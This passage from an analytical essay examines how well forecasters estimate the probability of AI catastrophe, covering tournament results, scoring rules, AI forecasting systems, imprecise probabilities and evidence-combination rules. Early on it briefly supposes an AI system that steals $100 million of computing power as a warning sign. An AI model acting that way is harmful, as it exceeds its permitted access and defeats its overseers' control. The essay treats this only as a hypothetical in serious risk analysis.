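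| The precursor happens | 87% | 31% |
| It doesn't happen | 76% | 8% |

One precursor leaves Anna and Ben far apart. If three occurred, each four times as probable under the dangerous model regardless of whether the others occurred, Ben would reach 80%, where Anna began, and Anna would be at 90%. Precursors that failed to appear would bring them together more slowly, because the chance of a precursor not appearing is 60% under the dangerous model and 90% under the other, which isn't a large difference.

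The proposal also undercuts the post's stronger claims. Precursors can work only if the rival models predict different things before the catastrophe. If they do, the evidence was never neutral in principle, and people just hadn't worked out what their models predict. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* draws a similar distinction between "proximate" estimates, such as how often current safety techniques fail, and the "ultimate" estimate of extinction. Researchers can measure the first kind, but getting from those measurements to "15%" takes a series of further judgements about things that have never happened. A written agreement would at least force people to make those judgements before they see the result.

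This requires rival companies and commentators to commit themselves before a test, but not a treaty between governments. Choosing the precursor is harder. Failed safety tests come early and often, but a sceptic can accept many of them and still expect people to stay in control. An AI system with $100 million of stolen computing power would sway almost anyone, but by then there might be little time left to act on the agreement.

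## How accurate have judgement-based forecasts of rare and distant events been?

A forecaster who has no tested model of AI catastrophe could still support her probability with a record of accurate forecasts. People trust thermometers without knowing how they work, because the readings have agreed with those of other thermometers for years. If some people reliably gave good probabilities for events like AI catastrophe, we could trust their judgement in the same way, and an externalist like Kinney would have a reason to listen to them. But good forecasters have mostly earned their records on questions whose answers were known within a couple of years, such as who would win an election.

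### The tournament of 2022

The largest attempt to collect careful forecasts of threats to humanity is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a white paper from the institute, the company Good Judgment adds the most accurate people on its public forecasting site to its pool of superforecasters, though most superforecasters in the pool qualified another way. Researchers have found that superforecasters stay accurate over several years of questions about world politics.

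The institute could not reward participants in 2022 for accurate forecasts about 2100, so it used a method called reciprocal scoring, which Rose Hadshar describes in a summary she wrote with the institute. On questions about dates after 2030, each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those who predicted the others' answers best got the highest scores. The institute also gave prizes for good written arguments, and participants revised their forecasts in teams.

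Two of the questions were about AI. One asked whether AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and the other whether it would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Neither covers a world in which AI systems permanently disempower people without killing them, and the first covers disasters that most of humanity would survive. These are the median probabilities:

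| Event | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. But the groups overlap, since a quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, which is lower than the typical superforecaster's estimate. Only about 30 AI experts answered, and they weren't a random sample of their field. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader quotes the finding that 42% of the experts across all fields had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another points out that 51% of the experts dropped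 out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that the experts willing to spend months on such a project were unusually open to strange ideas.

A separate survey of the public gives a more basic reason to doubt all these numbers. When the institute asked people for the odds of extinction as "1 in so many", their answers were about a million times lower than when it asked for a percentage. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may answer 1% to one question and 1 in 100 million to the other. An employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller among the participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. That is plausible, but even an effect ten thousand times smaller would be a factor of 100, far more than the eightfold gap between the two groups.

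### Four months of argument

Skilled forecasters who shared their evidence did not end up with similar probabilities of extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other, although the institute had rewarded people for sharing their best arguments. If skill at forecasting were enough to find the right probability, we would expect their estimates to have converged.

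Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when their forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. This pattern could also arise without this bias, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only when it is far more capable than people would give ordinary forecasts for next year and alarming ones for 2100.

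Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting their own reasoning in the meantime. They also felt no connection with their team, which was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had never resolved such a complicated disagreement in a comment thread and kept wanting to set up calls. Better conversations might have helped, but the sceptics and the worried group also barely changed their forecasts in the institute's 2023 project, which was designed around discussion.

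Reciprocal scoring gives limited support to the lower estimates. Among the fifth of participants who were best at predicting the others' forecasts, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts. Hadshar says this is a reason to trust the lower estimates if people who predict others well also predict the world well. But the top fifth included only five AI experts. The superforecasters' higher scores also came from predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have discussed forecasting together for years.

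People who assume that everybody thinks as they do will score well at predicting other people's forecasts if their own view is common and badly if it is rare, whether or not it is true. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts. This could explain their low scores, in which case the scores would not be evidence about whether they are right.

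### How the short-range questions came out

The tournament also asked about events that would happen, or fail to happen, within a few years. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI. Here are the probabilities they gave to what AI systems went on to achieve:

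| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts thought each outcome was between two and four times as probable as the superforecasters did. AI systems did well on all four questions for much the same reason: language models improved faster than most people expected. The four results may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than a single result that the experts understood AI better. If the questions had been independent, the four ratios could be multiplied together to give about 65, which would be strong evidence.

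The experts were also too optimistic about green technology. In 2024, machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. In both fields, specialists expected faster change than generalists did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

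Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about improbable events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. The median may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but it wasn't more accurate than the trend rule.

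The institute had hoped that accuracy on the short-range questions would show whose views about the next century to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. This is a weak test, because the participants were all fairly similar in accuracy and, with only 38 questions, luck could have affected their scores a lot. The result still counts against the idea that either the people worried about AI or the sceptics are simply bad forecasters.

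Some other evidence supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, three quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. Their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly about right, but covered only a year. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that three of the forecasters or groups with strong results in a contest run by Scott Alexander also gave AI catastrophe higher probabilities than the typical superforecaster. The reader, who was also worried about AI, acknowledged that this might be why they noticed these cases.

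### What do mistakes about capabilities imply?

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, an OpenAI model reached 33%. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, published by the institute, concludes that the median expert is probably "substantially underestimating" progress. But as one reader objected, 33% is only five problems out of 15, and earlier systems had together solved three.

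In April and May 2026 the panel predicted the length of the software tasks that AI systems would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. That was slightly below both forecasts, with more than seven months of the year left.

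The forecasters' probabilities of catastrophe may not be too low by a similar amount, because capable AI is only an early step towards catastrophe, and a person can be wrong about that step and right about the later ones. A follow-up survey shows roughly how much this step matters to their forecasts. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants for the probability of extinction by 2100 if someone builds artificial general intelligence by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among about two dozen experts, it rose from 2% to 6%.

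So a superforecaster who became certain that such AI will exist by 2070 would typically still give extinction only a 1% chance. The experts' estimate would also rise, to about 6%. The ratio between the two groups' estimates would fall from about nine to six, while the gap would grow from 1.8 to 5 percentage points. Faster progress in AI gives both groups a reason to raise their estimates, but it doesn't show which group is right about what happens afterwards.

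The panel's answers from May and June 2026 are similar. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 2% probability that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Slow progress means that AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress means that it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Suppose an expert accepts both figures and, for simplicity, treats these as the only two possibilities. If surprising test results raise her credence in rapid progress from 20% to 60%, her overall probability rises from 3.6% to 6.8%, which is slightly less than double, even though she was very wrong about capabilities.

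These conditional probabilities are guesses too, and the same habit of mind could distort them. A forecaster who underestimated AI progress because she expects the world to change slowly may also be underestimating how quickly people could lose control of AI. But if she underestimated it for a reason specific to AI, such as doubting that larger models would keep improving, the mistake is irrelevant to whether people can contain the damage. We can't tell from AI's scores on mathematics tests which kind of mistake she made.

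### Can anyone score forecasts of very rare events?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we couldn't trust a forecaster's probability of AI catastrophe even if she had an excellent record on thousands of questions of every kind, because a record hardly shows whether a person overestimates very rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F reports them unchanged. G does the same except that he never goes below 1%, so he would say 1% for a one-in-a-million event.

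F is the better forecaster, but we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing this in their scores under the logarithmic rule, which scores people by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, we would need about a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that this kind of overestimation is undetectable in practice.

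Those enormous figures depend on F and G answering different questions, so that luck in which events happen swamps the small difference between them. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels, because they give identical answers to 99% of them. On the questions where they differ, F's average advantage under the logarithmic rule is about 0.0025 a question, with a random scatter of about 0.05. The number of such questions needed for a 95% chance that F comes out ahead is roughly

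$$\left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.05}{0.0025}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}100$$

where 1.645 is the usual statistical multiplier for 95%. That means about 110,000 questions of all kinds, or 1,100 if somebody selects only those about events with a true probability below 1%. This would be difficult but not impossible. Researchers could also check rare forecasts directly. If a forecaster gives 0.38% to each of a thousand independent events and 30 of them happen, she has been far too confident.

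For AI catastrophe, the more serious obstacle is the shortage of comparable events. Take the two medians for extinction, 0.38% and 3%. Each time an event of this kind fails to happen, the lower probability gains a little support, because it gave that outcome a probability of 0.9962 and the higher one gave it 0.97. The likelihood ratio is 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.027. For *n* independent events that all fail to happen, we multiply this ratio by itself *n* times, so to favour the lower probability by 20 to 1 we need

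$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{\ln(0.9962/0.97)} \approx 112$$

such events. If even one of them happened, it would favour the higher probability by about 8 to 1, and it would take another 77 or so non-events to cancel that out. For human extinction, no such set exists. We would need something like 112 separate civilizations that each build advanced AI, and someone outside them to count the survivors. A sceptic could instead count 112 technologies that people once feared would end the world, but she would first have to argue that they are similar enough to AI, which is the old difficulty of choosing a reference class.

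Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring rules encourage people to exaggerate. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who assigns a probability of 0 to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so Narayanan and Kapoor advise anyone with a wide range of estimates to choose the higher end. This is not quite right, because someone who thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 5.05%, which is near the middle of her range and is also the credence she should have. In any case, the 2022 tournament scored the questions about 2100 by comparing participants' answers with one another's. Their worry about that method seems better founded, since participants in a future tournament could score well by copying the medians the institute has now published.

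Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament and later at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that stating a probability makes a forecaster accountable. Someone who calls the risk "negligible" is also making a forecast, but nobody can tell when that forecast was wrong. If people give probabilities for nearer-term questions, we can see who is consistently surprised by AI, and perhaps stop listening when those people dismiss it as hype. Hickman's example of a forecast that did better than prose is Metaculus's combined forecast of whether Russia would invade Ukraine, which it did in February 2022. The forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade.

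Stated numbers also let other people find mistakes in a forecaster's reasoning, as one of Hickman's examples shows. She imagines a sceptic who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at one in a million and that of a certain huge cyberattack at 1%. If the attack happens, the sceptic raises her probability of catastrophe to one in a thousand. This breaks the rules of probability, because learning of the attack could multiply the original probability by at most 100, to one in 10,000, even if a catastrophe could never happen without such an attack. Nobody could have noticed the mistake if the sceptic had said only that she would be "much more worried".

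Hickman's reply is a good defence of asking people for numbers, but it is less helpful for deciding which number to believe, because the short-range forecasting records she wants to use have so far shown no connection with people's views on long-run risk.

### AI systems as forecasters

Several companies now sell AI systems built to make forecasts. These systems usually combine an ordinary language model with a program that guides it through a long search for evidence. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, judged that the best of these systems and the best human forecasters were too close to tell apart. In a recent Metaculus tournament of about fifty questions, people had taken the first two places and an AI system the third.

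Other comparisons are disputed. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published new results from an ongoing test of AI forecasters in *How well can large language models predict the future?* A reader objected that the results compared a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. Medians tend to be more accurate than individual forecasts, so this comparison would favour the superforecasters. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment argues that reports that AI will soon overtake human forecasters leave out important details. Good Judgment sells forecasts made by people, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

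There is as little evidence of how accurately AI systems forecast distant and unusual events as there is for people. Alexander asked two of these systems whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. These estimates are consistent, but nobody will know until 2040 whether they were any good, and all three forecasters may have reasoned in the same way from the same published material. When Alexander asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres, the systems gave 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement is spending heavily to bring about such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside the range where these systems are reliable. He admitted that this looked bad, since he expects other people to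 trust the systems too little.

AI systems could still help with one of the problems of scoring. The forecast about colds took five minutes and cost $8, so researchers could afford to collect thousands of forecasts about whether rare events will happen within a year. They could then check whether events that a system puts at 0.4% happen about four times in a thousand. Passing this test would be evidence that a system is accurate with small probabilities, which no ordinary forecasting record provides, but it would not show that the system can tell whether the risk is high or low for something as unfamiliar as losing control of AI.

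### Forecasts that ran for decades

Hadshar says there is limited evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts are. The most careful study comes from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and generalists for the probabilities of political changes up to 25 years ahead, and in 2023 he and three colleagues compared their answers with what had happened. Specialists did better than generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at forecasting which borders would change. This suggests that knowledge of a subject can sometimes improve forecasts decades ahead. But Tetlock asked about slow changes that had precedents, so a forecaster in 1988 could look at the countries that had already built nuclear weapons and ask which others resembled them.

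Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, commissioned a review of several hundred predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The reviewers reported in 2022 that, of the predictions they could score, nearly half of Asimov's and Clarke's had come true, but only about a tenth of Heinlein's. Karnofsky thought this record looked fine. Later that year the software engineer Dan Luu checked predictions by another set of well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and reached a much harsher conclusion because most of them had failed.

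A share of correct predictions is hard to interpret. Astral Codex Ten points out that anyone can be right every time by predicting that the sun will rise. Being right half the time is very good if the predictions were about surprising inventions, but not if they were about things already under way. The futurists mostly didn't give probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration, and reviewers had to decide what a vague sentence from 1964 meant. None of these predictions was about an event that would have prevented the reviewers from checking it.

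### Which skills could carry over?

Some of the skills that make people good at short-range forecasting ought to help at any range. Superforecasters tend to combine many kinds of information and look for biases in their own thinking, which should protect them from some errors about AI catastrophe, such as overlooking a whole route to it or giving probabilities that contradict each other. Combining forecasts could also help, because independent errors partly cancel. But if all the forecasters have the same gap in their knowledge or read the same few books, their median will be wrong in the same direction as they are, however many of them there are.

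Knowledge of AI may improve forecasts for some links in the chain. AI experts were less surprised than superforecasters by the progress of language models, so their judgement about how capable AI will become probably deserves more weight than their overall accuracy would justify. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting whether governments or companies can regain control after a serious failure. On that link, a superforecaster's experience of how institutions respond to crises might be worth more than an expert's knowledge of neural networks, though nobody has tested this.

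Expecting things to stay roughly as they are is the forecasting habit most likely to mislead. It worked well in the tournament, where assuming no change beat most individual forecasters. But a forecaster who gives every dramatic event a 0.1% chance will have an excellent record for now whether the world is safe or heading for a catastrophe in 2060, so her record is very weak evidence about which is true. This gives worried forecasters no advantage, because someone who expects a disaster in 2060 has the same near-term record.

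Direct evidence that short-range skill carries over to longer ranges would have to come from comparing the same people's accuracy on both. The next set of tournament questions resolves in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute can check whether people who forecast well over two or three years also did so over eight. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

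## What can be reported and acted on instead of a single number?

Governments and companies have to make decisions about AI before anyone can know whose forecasts to trust. Someone who can't justify choosing 0.1% over 25% could instead report "between 0.1% and 25%". This is an imprecise probability, a set or range of probabilities that a person uses when the evidence doesn't single out one.

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives an example of such evidence. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How probable is it that the next object will be toothpaste? Nobody has statistics on such bags, and there is no symmetry to support 50%. Any exact answer, such as 18% or 54%, seems arbitrary, and more computing power wouldn't help. Several philosophers, including James M. Joyce, conclude that the right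 response is a range, such as 10% to 80%, though Elga thinks ranges are a mistake.

A range can show how uncertain someone is about a probability, which a single number can't. Instead of giving 0.5 to both Alexander's fair coin and his unknown process, a person could give the coin exactly 0.5 and the process a range of 0.1 to 0.9. This partly answers Masrani and Chugg's complaint that people write guesses and measurements in the same notation.

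Ranges still require judgement, because somebody has to choose their endpoints. We update a range on evidence by applying Bayes' rule to each probability in it. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten turns a range of 0.1% to 25% into one of 1% to 77%, so evidence can widen a range. A person who claims total ignorance and starts with every probability from 0 to 1 will never narrow that range, because some starting probabilities are always extreme enough to outweigh the evidence.

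### Elga's two bets

Elga objects that ranges permit foolish choices. Suppose he tells a woman that he will offer her two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one straight after the other:

- Bet A: she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

If she takes both bets, she gains $5 whatever the weather, so refusing both is a mistake. Nobody with a single credence *p* in rain would refuse both, because at least one bet has a positive expected value for any *p*. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25*p* dollars, which is positive when *p* is below 0.6, and Bet B has an expected value of 25*p* − 10 dollars, which is positive when *p* is above 0.4.

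Suppose her credence is the range from 10% to 80%. Bet A is then worth between −$5 and $12.50, and Bet B between −$7.50 and $10. The natural rule lets her accept or refuse any bet whose range includes both positive and negative values. But then she may refuse A and, a moment later, B. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person always has exact credences.

A government could make the same mistake. Suppose it puts the chance of a serious accident with AI agents by 2030 at 10% to 80%. It is considering a construction programme that gains $15 billion if there is no accident and loses $10 billion if there is one, and a safety programme with those two pay-offs swapped. If it rejects the construction programme because an accident may be probable, and the safety programme because an accident may be improbable, it gives up the certain $5 billion it would gain by adopting both.

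### Rules for acting on a range

Supporters of ranges need a rule that stops the woman from refusing both bets without reducing her range to a single number. She could act on the midpoint, 45%, which would lead her to accept both. Elga replies that $45 would then have to be her exact price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. If her evidence is too vague to support a credence of 45%, it is hard to see how it could support a price of $45.

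Another suggestion is that refusing Bet A narrows her range to 60%–80%, so she then accepts Bet B. But this would mean that merely putting on a rain poncho instead of a suede jacket makes a person more confident of rain.

She could also refuse A while planning to accept B, and then do so. Elga objects that when Bet B arrives, its pay-offs and her view of the weather are the same as if nobody had offered her Bet A. Since she cares only about money, he thinks the earlier refusal can't affect what she should do. This objection is less convincing than the others. Elga himself looks at the two choices together when he condemns refusing both bets, so it seems odd to forbid her to do the same.

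Elga later conceded that his argument doesn't work against one rule. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he credits Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with explaining why. The rule judges each option by the lowest expected value that any probability in the range gives it. Before deciding on A, the woman considers what she would then do about B. If she accepts A, she will also accept B, because the two together guarantee her $5, whereas A alone could have an expected value of −$5. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B, which alone could have an expected value of −$7.50. Her first choice is therefore between a certain $5 and nothing, so she accepts A.

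Elga points out that a person who follows this rule will sometimes, strangely, pay to avoid learning something relevant. Suppose the stranger with the bag tosses a fair coin out of sight and offers her a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Its expected value is $2.50. He then offers to tell her whether "the coin landed heads" and "the next object is toothpaste" match, meaning that both are true or both are false. If they match, her probability of heads becomes her probability of toothpaste, 10%–80%. If they don't, it becomes 20%–90%. The bet's lowest expected value is negative in either case, so she would refuse it after hearing the answer. She would therefore pay up to $2.50 not to hear it.

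For AI catastrophe, the rule also makes most of the range irrelevant. A person whose range is 0.1%–25% would judge every precaution by its value at 25%, as long as she was sure it would help. A sceptic has no reason to accept a rule that always uses the worried group's estimate.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable series of decisions. Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't favour any particular number. He says that the same evidence may allow several credences, provided that each is exact. A person can publish a range to describe her evidence and still avoid the sure loss by using one number from that range for every related decision.

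### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

CSET has published a different proposal. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. He imagines a die with three faces that we have seen and three that we haven't. One of the seen faces has a star and the other two are blank. Three questions about the next roll have different answers:

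- How strong is the evidence that a star will come up? We know of one star on six faces, so the answer is 1/6.
- How probable is a star? One of the three faces we have seen has one, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3.
- How plausible is a star? Four faces either have a star or could have one, so the answer is 4/6.

Lohn calls the first answer belief and the third plausibility, terms from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics. "Belief" here means the strength of the evidence for a claim, not a person's credence in it. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the claim.

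He suggests that experts on AI risk give three numbers that add up to 1: the evidence for catastrophe, the evidence against it, and their ignorance. For the die, these are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To get a probability, he divides the evidence for catastrophe by the sum of the evidence for and against it. Different triplets can produce the worried group's 0.25. An expert who gives [0.25, 0.75, 0] knows everything relevant and thinks catastrophe fairly improbable. Another who gives [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] knows almost nothing, and 0.997 of her total is compatible with catastrophe.

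Lohn also shows that the two groups in the 2023 project could have agreed on the evidence for catastrophe and still given different probabilities. A sceptic with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and a worried person with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would give probabilities of 0.001 and 0.25, but they would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know. This example is hypothetical, since nobody asked the participants for triplets. Judging by the reasons they gave, Lohn thinks they did differ about the evidence for catastrophe.

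These results depend on Lohn's rule for turning a triplet into a probability, which leaves out the third number, ignorance. An equally reasonable rule would split the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe.

| Evidence for, evidence against, ignorance | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's rule | Probability if ignorance is split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
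| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.997 | 0.25 | 0.499 |
| Sceptic: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.5005 | 0.001 | 0.2505 |
| Worried: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.9985 | 0.25 | 0.4995 |

Under the second rule, the sceptic and the worried person differ by a factor of 2 instead of 250. Lohn's rule assumes that the unknown part resembles the known part. That is sensible enough for the die's hidden faces, but for the expert who is 99.6% ignorant, it means assuming that everything she doesn't know would divide in the same one-to-three ratio as the little she does know.

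In a footnote, Lohn says that his rule in effect treats ignorance as a starting probability of 50%. On that reading, the one-to-three ratio works like a likelihood ratio, which would lower a starting probability of 50% to 25% and one of 1% to about 0.3%. The triplet therefore doesn't determine the starting probability, which is much of what the sceptics and the worried group disagree about.

### Combining two experts

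The theory works best for witnesses. In Lohn's example, Mrs. Peacock is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of a murder. This gives us a belief of 0.8 that he did it, but no evidence that he didn't, because an unreliable witness may still be right. Then Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If there was only one killer, the witnesses can't both be reliable, yet multiplying their reliabilities gives that case a weight of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The case in which only Mrs. Peacock is reliable has a weight of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

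Two popular rules treat the impossible 0.6 differently. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest, so the belief that Mustard did it is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, so the belief stays at 0.2. Which rule to use depends on how far we still trust the witnesses after they have contradicted each other.

Lohn applies the same rules to two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% certain of an AI catastrophe. Suppose first that the remaining 85% and 80% count as evidence against one. The experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, which leaves 0.29 for conflict. Dempster's rule gives 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042, for both belief and plausibility. Yager's rule gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

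If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance instead, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe. Both rules then give a belief of 0.32 and a plausibility of 1. Lohn also treats each expert as only 30% reliable, which moves 70% of each triplet into ignorance.

| What the rest of each expert's answer means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
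| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

Dempster's rule turns 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is below both, again because it implicitly assumes a starting point of 50%. An expert who moved from 50% to 15% or 20% has seen strong evidence against catastrophe, and if the two experts' evidence is independent, combining it should lower the probability further. But if both experts started at 10%, their evidence raised their credences, with likelihood ratios of about 1.6 and 2.25, and combining it gives about 28%. The same two answers can therefore justify 4% or 28%, depending on a starting point that nobody has asked the experts about.

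Dempster's rule also does badly when experts conflict strongly. Lohn acknowledges that combination rules can have paradoxical results and cites a critique by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Suppose one expert is 99% certain that advanced AI will turn out harmless, another is 99% certain that governments will ban it, and each gives the remaining 1% to a third outcome, in which people lose control of it. Dempster's rule makes loss of control certain, because that is the only outcome both experts consider possible. Yager's rule gives loss of control a belief of 0.0001 and assigns the rest to ignorance, which is much more sensible but hardly informative.

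Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is rarely true of people who have read the same papers about AI. For shared evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which resembles the geometric mean of odds. If the two experts are 30% reliable, it gives a combined belief of 0.052, between their individual figures of 0.045 and 0.06.

Judea Pearl has often criticized this theory. Lohn cites his warning that belief and plausibility aren't always lower and upper limits on a probability. In Dempster's answer for the two experts, for example, both limits would be 0.042, which is far from either expert's number. But Lohn also quotes Pearl's concession that the theory offers "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered".

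Lohn acknowledges that the inputs are still guesses, which is a more basic problem. An expert who can't justify a probability of 0.25 can't justify an ignorance of 0.996 any better. Experts may even be less accurate with these numbers than with probabilities, which they have more practice estimating. Lohn says he wants people to think and communicate better about risk, and that accuracy isn't the main aim.

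Triplets also face Elga's objection, because somebody still has to act on them. Suppose a person with a belief of 0.001 and a plausibility of 0.997 will buy a ticket that pays $100 if a claim is true only for 10 cents or less, and will sell one only for $99.70 or more. She would refuse both of Elga's bets. She could convert the triplet to a probability first, but then she would be acting on a single number.

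Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is on each side, for the event and against it. This is the most useful part of the proposal, and it needs no arithmetic. An expert who answers "25%, but I have almost no evidence either way" tells a minister much more than one who answers only "25%". The minister would have to be careful with plausibility, however, because Lohn expects that high figures may motivate more aggressive policies, and a plausibility of 0.997 mostly reflects how little the expert knows.

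### When the number changes the decision

Sometimes people with very different probabilities should do the same thing. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of AI catastrophe by a tenth. Let *p* be the risk without it, *L* the loss from a catastrophe and *c* the cost of the measure. By expected costs and benefits, the measure is worth taking if it saves more than it costs:

$$\frac{p}{10} \times L > c, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{10c}{L}$$

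The table applies this to one person who puts the risk at 0.1% and another who puts it at 25%. The dollar figures assume a loss of $1,000 trillion.

| Cost as a share of the loss | Cost in dollars | Risk above which it pays | Person at 0.1% | Person at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | $50 billion | 0.05% | Acts | Acts |
| 0.001 | $1 trillion | 1% | Doesn't act | Acts |
| 0.03 | $30 trillion | 30% | Doesn't act | Doesn't act |

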